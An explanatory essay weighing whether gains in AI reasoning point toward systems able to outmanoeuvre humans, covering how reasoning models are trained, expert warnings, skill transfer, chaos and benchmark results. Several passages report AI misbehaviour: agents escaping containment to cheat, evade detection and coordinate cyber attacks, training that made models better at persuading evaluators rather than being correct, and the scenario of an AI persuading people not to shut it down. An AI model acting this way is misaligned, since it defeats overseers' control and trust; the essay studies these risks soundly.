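# Does progress in AI reasoning point toward systems that could outmanoeuvre humans?

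## The argument and its terms

A language model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Since 2024, developers have trained some models, called reasoning models, to work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models solve problems in mathematics, programming and science that earlier models could not. Some researchers conclude that systems able to outwit people are close. Others accept that the models have improved but do not think such systems are close.

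The case for worry runs through speeches, essays and government papers, and rarely appears whole in any of them. Put in order, it has five steps:

1. Models have become better at reasoning in many steps, and faster than most people in the field expected.
2. The skill that solves a long problem also serves for planning against an opponent.
3. Models already converse and read people well enough to put such plans to use.
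4. The remaining capability gaps (the distance between what AI systems can do and what skilled people can do at the same task) could close soon.
5. A system able to outwit people could escape their control.

These are quite different kinds of claims. Anyone can check step 1 against test scores and old forecasts, while step 4 is itself a forecast. Step 2 holds that a skill carries over from one kind of task to another, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has given a theoretical case for it. Much of the argument depends on this step, because if it is false, a model could go on winning mathematics prizes for years without getting any better at bluffing.

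### How a reasoning model works

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper of October 2023, describes how developers build a language model in two phases. In the first, pre-training, the model goes through millions or billions of documents, predicting each next word. Its guesses are random at first. After a wrong guess, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts act on one another, to make the right word a little more likely. By the end, the model predicts the next word of a randomly chosen document much better than a person can. In the second phase, fine-tuning, developers train the model on a smaller, carefully chosen set of data so that it responds to questions as a user would want.

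Although pre-training does not specifically target reasoning, the documents include worked solutions and legal arguments, and a model that predicts those well has learned something about how their steps follow from one another.

A reasoning model gets further training by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as an equation with a known solution or a program that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, writing out its intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and then an answer. A checker marks the answers, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make chains like the successful ones more likely. In the simplest version, nobody grades the steps. Habits such as splitting a problem up, checking a result or starting again become more common because they tend to lead to right answers.

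Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a single wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes correctly with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 99% per step, that rises to 82%. This also suggests why the method needs a fairly good model to begin with. At 70% per step, only about one attempt in 1,250 comes out right, so the checker has almost nothing to reward. Real chains of reasoning fail less often than this, since a model can sometimes catch its own mistake and go back.

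The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, uses a riddle to show the difference between models that work through reasoning steps before answering and models that don't. The riddle asks what is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until someone drowns it. The model without reasoning steps immediately answers "sugar cube". It then defends this line by line, arguing that sugar is white but looks dark in coffee, and that people may keep it in a high cupboard. This explanation can't improve the answer because the model has already given it. The reasoning model first works out what each line suggests, then tests a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the text. Its reasoning is untidy, and at one point it rates the pencil and the candle as good fits for a reason that makes little sense. It then returns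 to the words "morning light", which point to coffee, and answers "coffee bean".

Longer thinking raises scores because writing out steps gives a model more computation and lets later steps use earlier results. A model uses a roughly fixed amount of computation on each word it produces, so a one-word answer to a hard question gets very little. Users had found a crude version of this technique before reasoning models existed. The UK government noted in 2023 that telling a model to think "step by step" significantly improved its results in maths and logic.

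A model can also use computing time to attempt a problem repeatedly. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. This helps only if something can pick out the good attempt, which is easy for a program with tests and much harder for an opening offer in a negotiation. Longer reasoning doesn't always help either. Reasoning models also produce chains of thought that wander or repeat themselves, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

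A model on its own returns text and stops. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps. Developers wrap the model in ordinary software, called a scaffold, which prompts it for a plan, carries out the first action (such as running a program or opening a web page), feeds back the result and prompts it for the next one. The agents of 2023 mostly got stuck in loops or failed at some crucial point. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts success on hour-long software tasks above 40%, up from under 5% in late 2023, and later models have exceeded that figure. Agents matter here because a plan against an opponent has no effect unless someone or something carries it out, notices what went wrong and tries again.

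### Who has made the argument

In a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, which it said was not official policy, the UK government wrote that the capabilities of the most advanced models "have appeared faster than we expected". It also reported some experts' concern that future systems would seek more influence for themselves and reduce human control, "although this is contested". The surprise was about capabilities in general, such as fluent writing, working code and exam results, while reasoning was still a weak point. The government's accompanying *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) records that models "often fail at simple problems", and that strong evidence was lacking that they could reliably infer what other people believe. Steps 1 and 3 were therefore much weaker in October 2023 than they look now.

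Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said at a Toronto event in June 2025 that AI kept improving at reasoning and had passed the level many experts had expected by that year. Pique Newsmagazine covered the event in *AI systems may make mistakes now but are quickly getting smarter*. Hinton also argued that mistakes don't show an inability to reason. A model may get an easy problem right, take longer over a harder one and fail completely at one harder still, but he said people stumble in the same way and are still considered able to reason. He added that an AI smarter than people would come up with schemes they had never thought of and would win any argument with them.

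By December Hinton was "probably more worried" than before. *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better* (Ma, 2025) quotes him telling CNN that AI had "progressed even faster than I thought", particularly at reasoning and at deceiving people. That month, in *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution*, Hinton (2025) took the argument to step 5, saying that people will not be able to turn such a system off "because it will persuade us not to".

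According to the same essay, most experts believe that AI will become much smarter than humans at almost everything within 20 years. But two years earlier, the UK government had reported that many researchers, "if not most", did not expect AI to match people's general abilities in that time. The arrival of reasoning models between the two statements may explain part of the difference, and loose use of "most" may explain the rest.

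Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has linked reasoning to planning more explicitly. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio described advances in reasoning, programming and abstraction that Bengio and others had not expected for many years, and attributed the jump to o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models. Bengio argued that such advances made it more plausible that machines would move from chatting to pursuing goals over complex tasks, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to build such machines, since replacing a worker requires longer-term planning. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (September 2026), Bengio called recent cybersecurity incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. A week later, in The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua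 Bengio* (2026), Bengio named the manipulation of human behaviour by autonomous agents as one of the dangers.

Hinton and Bengio understand as well as almost anyone how these systems learn. That expertise gives them less of an advantage in judging whether a clever argument can persuade a bank, a court or an army, and step 5 depends heavily on the answer.

### What counts as outmanoeuvring people

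To outmanoeuvre people is to get a result they are trying to prevent, through better prediction, planning, persuasion or deception rather than greater resources. A model that proves a theorem has not outmanoeuvred anyone, because nobody was trying to stop it. Nor has a fraudster who fools a few hundred people by sending ten million clumsy emails, because the fraud succeeded through volume. The distinction between skill and resources is harder to apply to AI, because a developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once, and whether to count the copies as skill or resources is partly a matter of choice.

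How hard it is to outmanoeuvre humans also depends greatly on who the opponent is. The easiest case is one person in a bounded contest, such as a hand of poker, a debate or a negotiation over a price. The rules don't change, the contest ends, and the person has to rely on their own thinking.

A trained organisation is harder to beat. In a bank's fraud department, several people look at the same events, with written procedures and records of earlier attacks, and an attacker who fools one of them still has to fool the others. A society's institutions (its courts, legislatures, markets and armed forces) are harder still to beat, because they can change the rules halfway through, seize what the other side has gained, or cut the power.

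Hinton moves between these scales. His claim that an AI would win any argument is about individuals, while his claim that it would talk people out of switching it off is about whoever runs the data centre, which in practice means an organisation with a state behind it. The UK government annex sets the bar higher still for an AI that threatens humanity's existence, which would have to outpace mitigations, gain control over critical systems and avoid shutdown. A model that persuades individuals in ten minutes has done what a good con artist does. Showing that it could outmanoeuvre a bank takes a separate argument, and showing that it could outmanoeuvre a government takes another.

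### Being able to and being disposed to

Steps 1 to 4 concern what AI systems could do. Step 5 also depends on something leading them to do it. According to the UK government paper, a system must have both a disposition to reduce human control and capabilities that succeed despite countermeasures in order to do so actively. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people must have deployed the system where it has the access and permissions to do harm.

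Disposition and ability do not always occur together. One early chatbot told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Its developers had not intended this, and it had no evident means of carrying out the threats. A chess program, by contrast, beats any living player but has no tendency to do anything except play chess.

The disposition can come from a person who instructs the system to work against others, in which case that person does the outmanoeuvring. It can also come from training, and the system is then misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still find its way around, but it had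 learned the wrong target. In another experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at persuading human evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. This result is also relevant to step 3, because the training produced a persuasive skill that nobody had asked for.

Events in 2026 have made the question of disposition less hypothetical. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified, including cyber attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, had found only rudimentary forms of such behaviour, in laboratory settings, where the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. The later incidents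 make it harder to be sure that agents will stay within the task they are given. They provide less evidence about ability at the largest scale, because an agent breaking out of a test environment has to overcome only one organisation's security, not a whole society.

### The replies

Critics answer the argument in three main ways. The first is that test results do not carry over to contests with people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lends this some support by describing an "evaluation gap", in which systems perform impressively in controlled tests and worse in real conditions. The second is that out-thinking people would not by itself give a system power, because it would still have to obtain the money, machines and authority that people guard. The third is that the remaining gaps will close slowly, if they all close. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and once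 Hinton's student, said at the Toronto event that he thinks "there's a limit" to the work a language model will be able to do.

Opinion on the speed of AI progress has fluctuated. The podcast host Rob Wiblin recalls that in early 2025, after the first reasoning models appeared, people began to expect transformative AI much sooner. By the end of that year, he says, they expected it later than they had before those models came out.

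## Why better reasoning might bring better strategy, and why it might not

A chess player choosing a move considers the opponent's possible replies, works out an answer to each, and rejects moves that lead to trouble. Someone working on a proof also searches through branching possibilities, following one approach until it gets stuck and then backing up to try another. Splitting a problem into cases and going back after a mistake help in both searches, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems makes such habits more common. This is the main theoretical reason to expect that a model that gets better at long problems will also get better at planning against people.

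A proof needs only one line of argument that works, while a plan against an opponent has to work however the opponent replies. If each side has three options per turn and takes two turns, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible sequences of moves. Someone solving a puzzle alone can stop at the first sequence that reaches the goal. A player who moves first against an opponent needs a plan that works for all nine combinations of replies the opponent could make. Finding that plan takes more work than solving the puzzle, but mostly the same kind of work.

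*Stratagem* (2026), a paper on training language models through games, gives an example of reasoning that carries over from one field to another: list all the cases, compute the expected payoff of each and pick the best. Its example of reasoning that doesn't carry over is "King usually wins, so bet", which is useful only in poker. Whether better reasoning brings better strategy depends on how much of strategy consists of general methods and how much consists of rules of thumb about particular games and people.

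### Bostrom's separate skills

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) allows that AI systems might differ widely in what they are good at, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter. The chapter lists six "superpowers" that would matter to a system trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Strategising means achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition. Social manipulation includes winning people's support and persuading them to release the system from human control. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if the system is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined.

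Bostrom argues that a system can use one skill to acquire others, so step 2 might hold even if the skills are separate. A system that was very good at AI research, for example, might build the social skills it lacked. On this account, even if doing mathematics doesn't directly make a model better at bluffing, it could help make the model a better AI researcher, which could then train itself or a successor to bluff.

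This indirect route makes step 2 harder to refute, but it also adds conditions. The system would need computers to train on, examples of bluffing to learn from and some way to tell good bluffs from bad ones. Human developers can take the same route, using current models to build training for future AI negotiators. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the summary quotes, objects on different grounds, arguing that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power.

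### The arithmetic of long plans

Better reasoning could also help by making models more reliable. As in the earlier example of a 20-step solution, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.5 and solving for n gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula, ln(s)/ln(p), where s is the success rate required for the task. The table shows some values.

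| Success per step | Steps completed with 50% success | Steps completed with 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 21 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |

Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the tasks a model can finish. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a benchmark of short questions, but it lets the model finish tasks ten times as long. Scores could therefore seem to level off while models become able to carry out much longer plans. The 90% column is often the more relevant one for outmanoeuvring people, because they rarely allow a second attempt once they detect the first. A fraudster with a 50% chance of being caught, for example, risks losing access to the bank on every attempt.

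Sceptics have used the same formula to argue the opposite. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that if a language model has a chance e of going wrong on each token (a word or piece of a word), the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is (1−e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as answers get longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replies that errors don't compound so evenly. If they did, a model asked the same question many times would fail often, but in practice its most common answer tends to be more accurate than a single attempt.

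Both arguments assume that the chance of error stays the same at every step, regardless of what happened before, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that required no planning. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But among those that answered without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

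The models also became less accurate from one turn to the next. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more they inserted, the more new mistakes the models made. Larger models had this problem too, but the reasoning models tested did not. The researchers then asked models to do as many additions as they could in one go with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed no more than six, while GPT-5 managed 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 additions. Negotiating is very different from adding up a list of numbers, but doing it well also requires keeping track of earlier steps, such as what each side has offered.

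The assumption about repairing mistakes has a more complicated history. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord examined agents' results on software and research tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures task length by how long skilled people take. A constant failure rate fitted the results fairly well. Each agent seemed to have a half-life, so doubling the length of a task squared the chance of success (50% became 25%). Ord withdrew the idea in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, convinced by a new analysis of the METR data that failure rates fall as a task goes on, and fall faster for people than for AI.

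In the newer model, an agent's chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power (t/T)ᵏ, where T is the length it completes half the time. A constant failure rate means k = 1, while k is about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people. On a task ten times as long as T, the chance of success is 0.1% with a constant failure rate, about 6% with the AI value of k and about 20% with the human value. On a task a tenth as long as T, the order reverses, with chances of about 93%, 84% and 74% respectively.

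Catching and fixing mistakes would produce curves like these, but so would a mixture of tasks in which some are easier per minute than others, as Ord had noted in 2025. Ord also pointed out that a computer could score all of METR's tasks and that none involved other agents. The tasks therefore can't show how failure rates change when somebody is trying to cause the failure.

### Opponents who adapt and hide things

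A correct step in a proof stays correct, but an opponent can turn a good step into a bad one by reacting to it. A bank that spots one forged document will recheck the others, so one error makes the rest more likely to be caught. An experienced investigator will look for the kind of step the attacker does badly. Opponents also conceal what they know, which mathematics does not prepare a model for. A poker player, for example, has to guess the other player's cards from bets meant to mislead.

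Some evidence suggests that models don't get better at reading other minds just because they get better at mathematics. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) collects several results on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. In one, OpenAI's o3 became less accurate on questions about higher-order beliefs (what Anna thinks Ben thinks) when it reasoned for longer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) attributes such failures partly to errors during long deliberation, and partly to models matching the multiple-choice options to the story instead of working out what the characters believe. The second fault may not matter much outside the tests, since a real negotiation has no list of options to match. o3 is also an old model by now. Still, the result is relevant to strategy because bluffing relies on higher-order beliefs.

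In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but the gains did not carry over consistently. On many other tasks, one model improved while the other got worse.

They attribute this to reinforcement learning changing which methods a model tends to use. Before training, Qwen used an average of 3.24 distinct approaches per question across repeated attempts, and afterwards it used 2.66, though about one in eight of its answers used an approach that hadn't appeared in the untrained model's 16 attempts at that question. Narrowing helps if the favoured approach suits the new task, and hurts if the new task needs one that training has made rare. Mathematics rewards finding the right answer and giving it every time, whereas a poker player who always bets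 the same way with the same hand is easy to beat.

*When Domains Interact* (2026) found that transfer can also be lopsided. Training a small model on any of four subjects improved its mathematics, but its logic and puzzle skills hardly improved unless it trained on logic and puzzles.

Developers could get around all this by training models against opponents. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), small language models played tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation game against copies of themselves. The opponent improves whenever the model does, so no trick works for long. After this training, which included no mathematics problems, one model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. *MARO* (2026) also reports that models improved at mathematics after training in simulated social settings with several agents.

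These results suggest that games and mathematics draw on some of the same habits. But they only show transfer from games to mathematics, and step 2 depends on transfer from mathematics to games. It may be more worrying that developers can train strategy directly, in which case it hardly matters whether training on mathematics would have produced it.

### Strategy has no answer key

Training of this kind needs a result that a computer can check. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. It lists five properties that help:

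- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one takes seconds;
- many can be checked at once;
- the check closely tracks quality;
- solutions can be ranked, rather than only passed or failed.

A mathematics problem with a known answer has the first four, but a plan to win a takeover battle has almost none of them. The result arrives months later, nobody can rerun the battle a thousand times, and a bad plan may succeed because the rival bidder ran out of money. Even afterwards, people may disagree about whether the winner paid too much. The essay predicts a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at tasks that are easy to check. If that is right, models could keep producing remarkable proofs while remaining mediocre at statecraft.

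This objection is weaker for the parts of strategy that can be checked quickly. A game has a winner, and a person usually agrees to or refuses a request within minutes. A company with millions of users can record many such answers. The experiment in which human feedback made AI systems more persuasive but not more accurate is a small example. This suggests that training will improve social manipulation sooner than long-range strategising.

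Simulations could fill in some of the rest by letting models fight thousands of imaginary takeover battles. But a model may learn the quirks of the simulated opponents. When Liu and colleagues trained models against a fixed opponent, the models learned to exploit that opponent's habits.

### Limits on prediction

Some things are unpredictable however well a system reasons. Heninger and Johnson (2023) make this argument in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially until they make any forecast useless. In the pinball game described in AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk on the table. After 12 hits it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, which turns an error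 the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Measuring the launch five times more precisely extends the forecast by only one bounce.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses three games to show how the room for improvement on human skill varies. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, computers play chess far better than people, and neither people nor computers can plan pinball shots well many bounces ahead. The question for step 2 is whether outwitting people is more like chess or pinball.

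AI Impacts thinks some of what strategy depends on may be too chaotic to predict, even with better reasoning. Neurons can behave chaotically, with small differences growing large in less than a second, so even a near-perfect copy of someone's brain might soon stop behaving like the original. That would rule out a scenario in which a system tries thousands of sentences on a simulated person and picks the one that works. Markets are hard to predict for a different reason. Traders look for patterns and act on them, which makes the patterns disappear.

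*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* replies that this argument would also rule out successful human planning. People live in the same chaotic world and still make plans that work, because they rely on its regularities, and nobody has shown that they have already found them all. You can also control something without predicting it. Rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum upright, although its free swing is chaotic. Similarly, a con artist doesn't need to know what the victim will say next, only that most people are afraid of losing their savings.

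I find it hard to see how chaos could protect people in general, since it limits both sides of a contest.

It rules out plans that depend on predicting a long chain of reactions exactly, but not plans that someone checks and adjusts every day, which is how most real plans work.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that extra intelligence helps more with short-term goals than with long-term ones, where even the best planners rely on rules of thumb. They point to Sweden, where doctors, lawyers and economists have higher measured cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that leaders may also need charisma, and that a trade-off between charisma and intelligence would produce the same pattern.

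### One ability or several

Step 2 would be much easier to accept if reasoning and strategy drew on a single general ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 argument against treating benchmark scores as evidence of such an ability. Chollet argued that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data without giving a system any general capacity to reason. If he is right, a model trained on vast numbers of mathematics problems may be no better prepared for a negotiation unlike anything in its training.

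Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks and found that a single component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a figure of 75% across 156 models. This is partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half the variation in the main factor. Zhu also found that several factors predicted a model's score on an unseen benchmark slightly better than one did, although one factor predicted better under some methods.

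Krakauer's results hint that reasoning models have made the pattern of abilities across models less uniform. One component explained 92% of the variation at its peak in 2023–24 and 64% after reasoning models arrived, but the later figure rests on only four models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which reduces each model's abilities to a single score, acknowledges that the score can't describe them fully. Some models, for example, are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

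Zhu's twelve benchmarks cover academic knowledge, coding, following instructions and professional work, but none tests a model against an opponent. The high correlations therefore show that models that do well on one written test tend to do well on the others, but they don't show whether those models are also better at strategy.

### What would count as evidence

The cleanest test of step 2 would be to take two copies of one model, train one further on mathematics and programming alone, and have both play skilled people at games with hidden information. If the trained copy won more often, and kept winning after its opponents had studied its play, that would be good evidence for step 2. If its mathematics improved but its results against people didn't, that would be evidence against it. Researchers would need to repeat the test on several models, because Qwen and Gemma responded so differently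 to the same training.

Comparing an old commercial model with a new one gives much weaker evidence, because the company may also have trained the new one on games and negotiations. Bostrom's indirect route needs a different test, in which one model designs training to make another a better negotiator.

A model that makes fewer errors per step than its opponents should gain a bigger advantage as a contest gets longer if reliability matters most, but its advantage should shrink if the limits on prediction matter more. Testing the model against the same people in short and long contests would show which effect is stronger.

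## Progress on reasoning tests

Step 1 of the argument, that models have become much better at reasoning in many steps, is the easiest to check, because researchers have scored models on written tests for years. The early tests covered school mathematics. GSM8K, from 2021, consists of word problems such as how many hair clips a girl sold in two months if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May (72). Top models scored above 90% within two years, according to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions. MATH, a set of harder problems from school competitions, stayed useful only a little longer. Once models get nearly everything right on a test, researchers can't use it to tell which model is better, so they write a harder one.

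### Mathematics with known answers

FrontierMath is a harder test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had mathematicians write original problems, each with a definite answer that a computer can check. It keeps most of them secret but has published a few samples. In one, the solver must find a polynomial of degree 19 that meets several conditions, then compute its value at 19. The answer has 25 digits, so a model can't guess it. The hard part is recognising that the polynomial is a rescaled member of a known family, the Chebyshev polynomials, after which only arithmetic remains.

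The hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025 with 48 research-level problems, and the best score at the time was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and in early 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished strong models from one another.

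OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48, which raises the suspicion that the answers leaked into its models' training data. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of the others. This is the opposite of what a leak would produce, though the difference was not statistically significant. A leak couldn't explain the later score either, because a model that had memorised all 28 answers and could solve nothing else would have scored 58% on the original set.

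### Puzzles without instructions

François Chollet, who objected that benchmarks measure trained skill, designed a series of tests called ARC-AGI to avoid this problem. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, "before" and "after". The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one public puzzle from the first version, the "before" grids contain green outlines on a black background. In the "after" grids, yellow fills every area that green completely encloses, while outlines with a gap stay empty.

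ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with harder rules. At least two members of the public, with no training, solved each task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Up to ten people tried each one, so a task could qualify even if most of them failed, and a typical person may not be able to solve them all. In May 2025 Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

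ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. It scores a model by how many actions the model needs compared with the typical person who finished the same level, so a model that tries everything loses points.

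The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every game at the launch in March 2026, while the best models scored under 1%. The later scores come from OpenAI, ARC Prize and Mowshowitz.

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not on the same games |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
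| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | no score |

The two setups differ in how much of the model's earlier work they keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but without the reasoning behind them it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the setup also cut the oldest part. The adapted setup keeps the earlier reasoning and summarises a long history instead of cutting it. On the public games, these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

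OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its complaint seems fair, since human players didn't have to forget their reasoning after each move. ARC Prize now reports both scores but maintains that a truly general system should cope with the standard setup.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives scores for different amounts of reasoning. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at the "low" setting and 62.7% at the highest. On the adapted setup it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, so memory made more difference than extra reasoning. At the highest setting it also used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models, even after models learned to finish the games.

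This result matters more for the argument than another mathematics score would, because someone entering an unfamiliar negotiation also has to work out the rules and what each side can do without wasting many moves.

### Problems nobody had solved

FrontierMath and ARC-AGI use problems whose answers are already known. In late 2026, AI also found answers that nobody knew. The most famous is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The proof came in November with the help of AI.

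A month earlier, AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Suppose a host has a list of three-part conditions, such as "Ann comes, or Bob stays away, or Carol comes", and wants to know whether any guest list satisfies them all. With n guests there are 2ⁿ possible lists. Methods faster than checking every list have existed for decades, but the hypothesis was that the time any method needs must still grow exponentially, multiplying by some fixed factor above 1 with each added guest. The new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than that, but it may still grow faster than any fixed power of n, so the more famous question of P versus NP remains open.

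OpenAI released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 26, with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic also posted a refutation, and says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

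People contributed more to some other results. An internal Anthropic model disproved two related assumptions about how hard certain problems are, and the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof before publishing *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided Google DeepMind's agents as they proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

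At the other extreme, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, about 9%, so it would probably fail on an open problem picked at random. Still, 372 is far more problems than any mathematician could attempt in a career. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 resulting manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported.

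These proofs are strong evidence for step 1, and they rule out the explanation that models only repeat solutions from their training data. But they don't make strategy any easier to check. Although nobody had the answer to 3-SAT, a computer could check whether a proof was correct within a reasonable time, and no program can do that for a plan to win an election.

### Measuring tasks by their length

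Percentages on different tests are hard to compare. METR, whose data Toby Ord used to study how agents fail, measures instead how long a task a model can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, called the 50% time horizon. It takes four steps:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. They range from a few seconds' work to many hours.
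2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, try the tasks under the same instructions as the agents. METR averages the times of those who succeed.
3. An agent attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)ᵇ)

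where t is the time the task takes a skilled person, T is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals T, the fraction is 1/2. Suppose T is four hours and b is 1. The agent then has an 80% chance on a one-hour task, but it reaches 95% only on tasks of about 13 minutes.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so an agent's chance on a particular task may be higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, and somebody who already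 knew the code might need much less time.

In the March 2025 data, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added longer tasks and found that recent progress had been faster. The last column of the table converts its doubling times into yearly growth.

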